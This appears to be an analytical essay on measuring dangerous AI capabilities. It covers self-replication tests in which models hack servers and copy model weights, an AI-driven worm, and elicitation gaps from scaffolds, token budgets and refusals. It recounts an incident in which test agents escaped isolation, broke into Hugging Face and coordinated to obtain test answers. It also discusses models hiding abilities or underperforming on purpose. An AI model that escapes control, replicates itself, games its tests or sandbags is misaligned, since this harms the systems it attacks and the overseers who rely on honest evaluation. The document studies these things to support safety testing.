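Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, tested hacking and copying in one continuous task. They instructed ten models to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy running. The open Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The table shows how many runs reached each stage of the task for seven of the ten models, excluding runs in which the model refused.

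| Model | Runs | Broke in | Copied the weights | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

The Claude and GPT models in the table nearly always broke in, so hacking ability explains almost none of the differences in their results. GPT-5 got into the server in 45 of 47 runs and transferred the weights 20 times, but it never made a working copy because it never started the software that runs the model.

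Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three months apart, the success rate rose from 16% to 81%. Most of the gain came from one step. Opus 4.5 started the software in 26 of its 37 runs, but the copied model answered a request in only 6 of those. Opus 4.6 started it in 34 runs and got an answer in 29. If Opus 4.5 had been as good as its successor at that last step and no better at anything else, its success rate would have been about:

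(26/37) × (29/34) ≈ 60%

This calculation mostly avoids the problem of assuming that the steps are independent, because the rate for the last step counts only runs that passed the earlier ones. Most of the difference in the final results came from getting a piece of server software to work, so a tester who looked only at those results might wrongly think that Opus 4.6 had acquired a new and dangerous skill.

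The two small Qwen models ranked in opposite orders on hacking and copying. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke in more often than Qwen3.6-27B (81% of runs against 58%) but made a working copy after a much smaller share of its break-ins (16% against 57%). The first gap is about twice its standard error and the second more than three times, and both models used the same scaffold and the same type of chip. A single ability does not seem able to produce this reversal.

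The stage results suggest a less interesting explanation, that the models differed mainly in how reliably they handed over the work. After breaking in, each model was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. The 27B model did so after 27 of 28 break-ins, and the 35B model after only 10 of 25. Once the second agent was running, it made a working copy 59% of the time for the 27B model and 40% for the 35B model, a gap that could easily be chance. Air and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model also lost the most runs at this handover. A benchmark that tests each stage separately would miss this problem.

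A copy can make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. In another test, a larger Qwen model had to set up a copy and launch it against the next target, and it produced a working copy in only two of 32 runs.

All the targets were easy because each had one planted flaw and no defences, and the model already had the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with chips powerful enough to run the model. Their success rates don't include this step, so the chance of replicating in the real world is lower, perhaps much lower.

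### Retries, tools and smaller devices

Another experiment shows that retries can make up for a high failure rate. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer. An open model small enough to run on one high-end chip chose the worm's attacks. The worm correctly identified a machine's flaw in 82% of attempts and gained full control in 44%. In 15 week-long trials on a network of 33 machines, it took over an average of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4 of them.

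The worm therefore took control of 70% of the machines, well above its 44% success rate on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, however, five tries per machine would have given it control of about 94% of them (1 − 0.56⁵). Presumably, there were some machines it could not have taken over no matter how many times it tried. Like the Palisade targets, these machines all had planted flaws and ran no security software, so the worm would do worse on a well-defended network.

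The worm's success at copying itself depended heavily on its scaffold. The model kept making errors when setting up the software on a new machine, so the researchers gave it tools built for that task. With them, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. Copying went from the weakest stage to the strongest without any change to the model. In these trials, the worm copied only its own program, while the model ran on a shared set of chips. In a separate test, the worm also had to set up the model on the new machine, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

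Anthropic has studied replication on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), it reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials.

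GLM-5.2 finished none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, which is compatible with its result in Anthropic's test because that test required much less hacking. The simulated devices had no login, and the model directing the work ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. This is a fair criticism of the test as a demonstration of replication, because the test left out some of the hardest parts. Hardware is also a serious limit. Zhou and Freeman ran a model across 15 television boxes, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. They still expected small models to match GLM-5.2's performance on the test by the end of 2026 if past progress continued.

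### Why a compound ability arrives late

Replication combines several other capabilities, and a model cannot replicate without the necessary ones. For example, it must be able to install software to set up a copy of itself. The component capabilities can exist without replication, however. GPT-5 broke into servers but failed to set up a copy.

A capability that combines several others, such as autonomous replication, will usually appear later than its parts, even if a single general ability drives them all. Suppose testers say a model has an ability once it succeeds at least half the time. If replication requires four independent stages that improve at the same pace, each must reach a success rate of about 84% before the whole process reaches 50% (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). As the stages rise from 50% to 84%, testers will record all four abilities as present and replication as absent. Replication is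 then separable from hacking in the sense that it appears later, but the delay is not evidence that replicating is a distinct skill.

Better evidence would be a model that reliably did worse on the whole process than its results on the individual stages predicted, after accounting for retries and links between stages. Even then, the first explanation to consider would be a general weakness in chaining steps.

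A developer might hope to prevent replication by keeping a model bad at one stage, since one weak stage can block the whole process. Copying is a poor choice because it is mostly software work that customers want. A better scaffold could also make up for the weakness, as Guan and colleagues' tools did. Persisting might be a better choice where it depends on evasion, which has fewer legitimate uses.

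An ability that depends on several stages can also improve very quickly once its last weak stage improves. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. Testing only the parts is reasonable if developers test all of them. A hacking test alone would not have revealed the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because both models succeeded in almost every break-in attempt.

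### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models used some of these component abilities against real systems. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off, when they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

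Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out "end to end". The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw this as the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long feared, although the immediate damage was limited.

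METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the incident. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments worked together through a message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to try to get the answers to their test.

The models thus showed they could leave an isolated environment, attack a real company's systems without human direction and coordinate with many other agents. Using so many agents also allowed many attempts. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of breaking in, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. The agents shared information, so their attempts were not independent, but a low success rate for a single agent would still have been little protection.

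There is less evidence about persistence. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded, while OpenAI missed several chances to notice the agents' activity from late May onwards. OpenAI may have missed them more because its monitoring was weak than because the models were good at hiding.

OpenAI was running the agents as part of its own tests, so their number is not a sign of replication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Copying themselves to new computers would not have given them the answers to those tasks, so the incident is poor evidence about whether they could have done so.

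## How testing effort distorts capability profiles

The second premise of the argument for separability is that a model's uneven results reflect the model and not the way people tested it. Any score depends both on what the model can do and on how much of that ability the testers bring out. The shortfall is called the elicitation gap:

elicitation gap = best score the model could have reached − score in the test

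Nobody can observe a model's best possible score, so testers usually discover a gap between that and the measured score only when someone tries harder and the score goes up. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve results as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The gap distorts the shape of a model's capability profile because it differs between domains. Testers work harder on some domains than on others, and the same effort raises some scores much more than others.

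### Scaffolds and tools

AISI tested how far a better scaffold could raise one leading model's hacking results. In two weeks, its researchers rewrote the model's instructions, improved its tool for typing commands and changed how it organised long tasks. The model's score on AISI's cyber development set rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

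The effect was once larger in programming. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by almost 40% over a basic scaffold. AISI later saw the difference shrink. Scaffolds may have become less important, the benchmark may have been close to its ceiling, or scaffold builders may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

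*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that the same model's score on the public SWE-bench leaderboard varies between scaffolds by a median of 15.6 percentage points. But different teams submitted those entries, and some worked harder than others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, testing three open models in three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for only 0.3%. The scaffold mainly affected token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

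How much a scaffold improves the same model's score depends on the test and on the scaffold it is compared with. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming scaffold. METR (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple scaffold, on its own tasks and found that Claude Code had no advantage with Opus 4.5. It came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled comparisons, about what chance would produce.

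*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) measured how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests using websites. Both figures are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. If the difference is real, scores for capabilities that rely on websites, such as renting servers for self-replication, may depend more on the scaffold than coding scores do.

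Adding tasks would not solve this problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, because every new task would carry the same bias towards models that suit the scaffold.

### Token budgets and attempts

Testers also limit how many tokens a model can use, which keeps costs down but may stop the model before it finishes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual and the same scaffold throughout.

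| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
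| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A tester who kept to the usual budgets would underrate these models by about 12 points on expert knowledge and hardly at all on medicine, so part of the apparent difference between the two subjects would come from the budgets. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it rests on only 12 problems. Raising the HealthBench budget more than 600-fold barely improved scores, so a small budget does not always explain a low score.

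Models get much better at hacking when they have larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models benefited more than older ones, so a small fixed budget can also understate progress from one generation to the next.

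AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over about 4.6 doublings. A developer who tested only at the smaller budget might conclude that the model was well below a danger threshold that it could cross with more tokens.

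The number of attempts allowed also affects scores, as it did on RepliBench. According to Epoch AI's notes on cyber benchmarks, OpenAI counts a cyber range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, but reports the average success rate of single attempts on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt at either test would score 10% on CVE-Bench and, if its attempts were independent, 81% on the cyber ranges. It would seem much better at cyber ranges than at attacking web applications, even though it was equally reliable at both.

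Several short attempts can also work better than one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. These figures count a question as solved if any attempt was right, so they are realistic only where the user can recognise a correct answer. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but someone following a laboratory procedure may learn that it was wrong only after a lot of expensive work. Allowing many attempts is therefore more realistic in a hacking test than in a biology test.

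### Checkpoints

A developer may give testers an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training) and then release a later one under the same name. This happened with Mythos Preview. The first checkpoint finished only one of AISI's two ranges, and the newer one finished both. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model.

Epoch AI thinks the two checkpoints help explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview. The early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic's partners received in April was much better at exploit development. Some critics who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were looking at results from the early version. Several of the benchmarks they relied on were also nearly saturated, which would have hidden much of the later version's lead.

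Combining results from different checkpoints of a model can make its capability profile look jagged. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a result on software tasks for an early version of Mythos Preview. A reader who compares that result with AISI's later cyber results might think the model was unusually specialised in hacking, when it may have improved at everything between the two tests. The conflicting results for Opus 5 may have a similar cause, since AISI tested an early version of that model too.

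### Refusals mistaken for inability

A model that refuses a task usually gets the same score as one that tries and fails. This is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the rest. AISI has often found these safeguards stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds, so a model that was equally good at biology and hacking could look worse at biology.

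Some refusals are easy to get around. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused cyber tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, so the testers repeated the refused tasks a few times. For closed models, the developer can provide a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's biology tests. Without such a version, testers have to decide how to score refusals, and in one of GPT-6 Astra's laboratory tests, whether the model reached its target depended on that decision.

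Refusals also affect tests of persuasion. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.25. Refusals lowered agreement by about a quarter, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.33 without them, so most of the disagreement must have other causes, such as differences between the tasks.

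In the same study, most tests of honest persuasion tracked general capability, while two of the three reliable manipulation tests did not. The more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, and each refusal counted as zero. Refusals could therefore account for at least part of this difference, which might otherwise suggest that manipulation is a distinct skill.

### Fine-tuning

Prompts and tools cannot always bring out an ability that further training would reveal. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks. The raw pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time, while a version with OpenAI's post-training succeeded 30%. METR's own scaffolding, which included prompts, tools and a way of choosing between possible actions, raised this to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. Scaffolding may therefore add little once a developer has trained a model to work well as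 an agent.

METR warns that this may not hold for dangerous tasks, because they may be less like the work that developers have already trained models to do. If so, elicitation gaps will tend to be larger in the domains that safety testers care about. A developer that sells a coding assistant has already worked hard to bring out its programming ability, but may have done nothing to bring out its ability to plan a laboratory procedure.

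*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but when the task was to write code, only fine-tuning worked on the models that were hardest to unlock. A tester who relied on prompting would have wrongly concluded that those models could answer questions but not write code. Because the researchers hid the abilities on purpose, the experiment does not show how often ordinary models have hidden skills.

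Models can also underperform on purpose when told to, and testers cannot always detect this. Some models can recognise a test, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use.

### How unequal effort changes a profile

Suppose a model would succeed at 80% of tasks in both cyber-offence and biology if testers got the best out of it. The testers spend two months on the cyber tests and measure a success rate of 75%, which is an elicitation gap of 5 points. They spend only two days on the biology tests and measure 50%, a gap of 30 points. Now suppose a second model is much better at biology than at cyber-offence, and the testers divide their effort in the same way.

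| Model | Domain | Could reach | Elicitation gap | Test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cyber-offence | 80% | 5 points | 75% |
| First | Biology | 80% | 30 points | 50% |
| Second | Cyber-offence | 60% | 5 points | 55% |
| Second | Biology | 85% | 30 points | 55% |

Unequal testing effort makes the first model look 25 points better at hacking than at biology, although it is equally good at both. It also hides the second model's 25-point advantage in biology, so that model looks equally good at both. Because unequal effort can create a jagged profile or hide one, finding flaws in the tests does not show that a model's real profile is smooth.

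The ranking of the two models within each domain is still correct, because the testers' neglect lowered both models' scores by the same number of points. If neglect lowers every model's biology score without changing their order, it cannot explain why one model is ahead in biology and the other in hacking. Such a crossing between models tested in one setup is therefore better evidence than the profile of a single model.

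But testing models with the same setup does not guarantee that their capabilities are elicited equally well. METR's early measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct scaffold, while GPT-5 does better with a more elaborate one called Triframe. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one choice of scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models, though the test covered only 15 customer-service tasks and random variation between runs was large.

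A scaffold that suits one model better than another can create a false crossing, where each model appears to lead in a different domain. Suppose that, with each model in its best scaffold, model A scores 70% in hacking and 60% in biology, while model B leads in both with 75%. If a shared scaffold lowers B's scores by 10 points but doesn't affect A's, A will appear to lead in hacking by 70% to 65%, while B leads in biology by 65% to 60%. A crossing is therefore more convincing if it appears with several scaffolds.

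### Which gaps to trust

The cause of a failure helps show whether more effort would fix it. In its guidelines, METR (2024) calls failures "spurious" if a small change would fix them on almost any task, as with refusals, formatting errors and giving up with most of the budget left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, have no obvious fix. A third group involves trade-offs, where a change that helps with one task could harm another. METR based these categories on experience and had not yet confirmed them by experiment, but they give testers a reason to read failed runs instead of only counting them.

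A gap between two dangerous capabilities deserves more trust when it meets the following conditions.

1. The scores in both domains come from the same checkpoint, and the testers either removed its safeguards or reported refusals separately.
2. The testers put similar, substantial effort into each domain. They improved the scaffold on practice tasks and then scored the model on different ones.
3. They raised the budget until scores levelled off. When comparing models, they used the same range of budgets and the same number of attempts for each.
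4. The gap appears with more than one scaffold, including the one that suits each model best.
5. Someone has read the failed runs and found that most of the failures were real.

Few published results meet all five. The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra does fairly well, because outside testers gave both models the same tests in each domain, and one important biology score hardly changed even without safeguards. But the biology tests relied more on question sets than the cyber tests did, so the testers may have brought out less of Astra's improvement in biology.

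The reversal between two small Qwen models in the replication tests is weaker evidence of a real difference in capability, because it came mainly from whether each model started a second agent. A clearer instruction might have fixed the failure to start one, so METR would probably call that failure spurious.

AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's models is more informative. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6. On the range "The Last Ones", it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. Each run had up to 100 million tokens, so a small budget is unlikely to explain the stall. However, AISI did not adapt its scaffold to GLM-5.2 and thinks it slightly underestimated the model. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

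Outside testers often cannot check every condition themselves. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, some of its conclusions relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR had not missed any elicitation technique.

### Are hard-to-elicit skills less available?

A defender of separability can reply that the elicitation gap matters in practice. If a model hacks well in a simple chatbot but helps with biology only after weeks of expert work, most people can use only its hacking skill. The two capabilities are then separable in use, even if the model can do both under ideal conditions.

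AISI recommends considering how much skill, knowledge and computing power different attackers have, and McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets help show what attackers with few resources could do. A score after light elicitation is a reasonable guide to what a casual user could achieve, and one after heavy elicitation is a better guide for a well-funded group. Testers who report both scores can show who has access to each capability.

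But the barrier to elicitation is often low. In AISI's cyber tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, and once one person builds a good scaffold, anyone else can copy it. The difficulty of elicitation also protects only against people who need to elicit the capability deliberately. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separately considers the possibility that something a model encounters in ordinary use could unlock dangerous behaviour without anyone trying to elicit it.

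## Dangerous skills that appear without specific training

Changes in training can sometimes show why skills rise together, which scores from finished models cannot. If a model gets better at hacking when its developer has trained it only on other things, hacking cannot be an entirely separate skill. Such transfer is the best evidence that skills share a common core. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which says it did not deliberately train several of its recent models in cybersecurity.

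### The origin of Mythos Preview's skills

Anthropic first made a claim of this kind about Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), its red team, which attacks the company's own models to find dangers, wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack. The team called the model's hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and said the same improvements made it better at fixing software flaws.

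Anthropic may, however, have trained Mythos Preview on attacks, using reinforcement learning. Hacking suits that method well because open-source software offers an enormous supply of targets, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic had already built the software for training coding agents, and it could have used its safety tests as hacking exercises. The model also improved very greatly at hacking, substantially at programming and less in most other fields, as one would expect from targeted practice. All of this is circumstantial, and nobody outside the company has produced direct evidence.

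One general improvement could also produce a lopsided gain, as the Rasch formula showed, and Mythos Preview does seem to have improved in general. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's models followed a clear trend on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index until Mythos Preview rose above it. He attributes this partly to Mythos Preview being larger than the Opus and Sonnet models.

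The gain in hacking was also broad. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, where a model receives a known flaw and must use it to run unauthorised code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview led on all three kinds of target: ordinary open-source programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and the core of the Linux operating system. It was also the only model tested that could exploit all of a set of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Practice on one kind of target would probably have produced a narrower gain, though practice on varied targets could have produced this one.

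Anthropic's account is therefore plausible but unproven. "Not explicitly trained" also doesn't rule out training that teaches the skill indirectly. A programming exercise in finding and fixing a memory error, for example, teaches much of what an attacker needs.

### Opus 5 as a test of transfer

Anthropic makes the more specific claim that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says the same about the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8. Comparing the two therefore gives an idea of how much a model's hacking ability improves when its developer doesn't deliberately train for it.

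The table adds Mythos 5. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards a complete exploit a model achieves. Models make 410 attempts, and the table gives the average for the half in which the scaffold prompts models that stop early to keep trying. The Firefox test starts from crashes that an earlier model found, and gives half marks for controlling a value inside the processor and full marks for a working exploit. The CyScenarioBench results cover nine of Irregular's long attack scenarios. The last column shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the newer Opus closed.

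| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench, average steps | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, at least half marks | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
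| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

(The Opus 5 system card gives Opus 4.8's first score as 38.5%. That is the share of targets on which it failed, as Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 makes clear, and the Anthropic card for Mythos 5 has the correct 61.5%. The mistake makes the improvement in discovery look more than twice as large as it was.)

Opus 5 made large gains in exploit development, supposedly its weak area. Working Firefox exploits rose from 22 in 250 attempts to 131, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues had found that only Mythos Preview could produce a complete ExploitBench exploit with the benchmark's standard scaffold. Two months later, Opus 5 produced complete exploits in about a quarter of its attempts despite having no deliberate cyber training, so leaving hacking exercises out of training evidently does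 not prevent a model from learning to hack.

Opus 5 may still have received some specific preparation. Anthropic trained it partly on text generated by other models, and does not name those models. If a Mythos model wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have picked up part of that model's skill. The training data also ran to May 2026, so it could have included public discussion of the flaws in ExploitBench, all of which had already been patched. This is less of a problem for OSS-Fuzz, because the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software.

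Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when the models had two hours for each task but fell behind when they had six. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so lenient judging could have inflated a model's score.

### Finding, starting and finishing

Anthropic interprets both the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox test results as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. However, the Firefox test gives the model crashes at the start and awards a half mark for completing the first part of an exploit, so it provides little evidence about the model's ability to find flaws.

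It does show that Opus 5 fell behind mainly in finishing. The three models differed moderately in how often they earned at least half marks, but enormously in how often they went on to finish.

| Model | Attempts with at least half marks | Working exploits | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

The evidence that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at discovery comes only from OSS-Fuzz, and that test may have reached its ceiling. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 scored on 78.7% of targets, slightly fewer than either of the others, although it made 17 full takeovers and produced a working Firefox exploit in 98% of attempts. All three models scored between 78% and 80%, despite their quite different strengths. It seems more likely that the remaining targets were too hard for all three, or had no flaw they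 could reasonably find, than that the models are equally good at discovery.

### Three explanations of the remaining gap

Opus 5 may trail because it lacked training that Mythos 5 had, because it is a smaller model, or because finishing an exploit is harder than finding a flaw, and these explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing training | Opus 5 trails at exploits but keeps up in equally hard work outside security, and practice would close the gap |
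| Smaller model | Opus 5 also trails outside security, wherever a task needs a large model |
| Harder task | The gap widens with difficulty in every field, and further general progress closes it without any security practice |

The first explanation depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, which the company has said very little about. It describes a mixture of public, private and synthetic data, followed by post-training to make the model a good assistant. The cyber chapters of the Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards contain no statement like the one about Opus 5. *Behold Mythos!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, training data and methods as undisclosed. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the same omissions for Opus 5.

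According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Anthropic presented the gap between the two models in exploit development as a deliberate result of keeping offensive cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. That explanation makes most sense if Mythos 5 was trained on such tasks. If neither model was, the lack of training cannot explain why Mythos 5 is better.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview in cyber skills. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5, but made 12 full takeovers to Opus 5's 4. In the Firefox test, it produced a working exploit in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. If Anthropic's account is right, neither model had explicit cyber training, yet Mythos Preview was clearly better at finishing exploits, so something else, perhaps size, can cause such a gap. If the account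 is wrong, every Mythos model may have practised hacking, and Opus 5's lack of that training becomes the natural explanation.

In the same figures, Opus 5 is ahead of Mythos Preview at discovery but behind it at exploitation. If that reversal were reliable, a single ability could not explain both results. But the lead in discovery is only 2.7 percentage points. With about 830 entry points, and assuming independent errors, the standard error is about 2 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

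A difference in size alone does not explain the results outside security very well. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, and comparable or ahead on many ordinary benchmarks. If Opus 5 were held back by its size, it should have trailed in more areas. Biology is more like hacking. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, but Anthropic cited other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in that field. A large model's advantage may therefore appear mainly in work that ordinary benchmarks do not measure. Mythos 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5, which is weak evidence that it is larger.

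Several results fit the idea that exploitation is the harder task. Cheng and colleagues found that every model could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside the engine's protected area, and only Mythos Preview reliably escaped it. Models seem to reach these stages in order as they improve, and Opus 5 reached most of them through general training. The six-hour results on ExploitGym would also fit if the easier exploits take less than two hours and the rest need a stronger model.

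AISI's results on simulated networks complicate all three explanations. An early version of Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for an early version of Mythos 5. On "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 at best and Mythos 5 reached step 21, although Mythos 5 completed more steps on average. If Mythos 5 had special practice, it therefore gained no clear advantage in attacking networks. These simulations rely on common weaknesses such as reused passwords, so they may seldom require an original exploit. However, Mythos 5 was ahead on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks.

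The gap can be explained without assuming missing training, but nothing published rules out missing training as a cause. Anthropic could do much to settle the question by stating whether it trained Mythos 5 on exploit development.

### What controlled experiments can add

Anthropic's comparisons don't isolate the cause of Opus 5's gains in hacking. The model differs from Opus 4.8 in many ways at once, so the gains could have come from better programming, better reasoning, more knowledge or some combination. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 also gained 10.2 percentage points on an internal test of organic chemistry and 7.7 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Either a shared core or training in chemistry and biology would produce such gains.

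Researchers using small open models can change one part of the training at a time. In the reinforcement learning experiments of 2025 and 2026 described earlier, training on one skill improved others, but unevenly. Mathematics improved with almost any training, while logic mostly needed training on logic. If all these skills drew only on one reasoning ability, training should have helped them more evenly.

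None of those experiments measured hacking, so applying their results to it requires some guesswork. The skills that gained least from training in other areas were also the rarest in the pretraining data. Working exploits are presumably much rarer on the internet than ordinary code, so general training should help models find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. Opus 5's results lean that way, although its gains in exploitation were large too. Opus 5 is also much more capable than the models in those experiments, and transfer may work differently at that scale.

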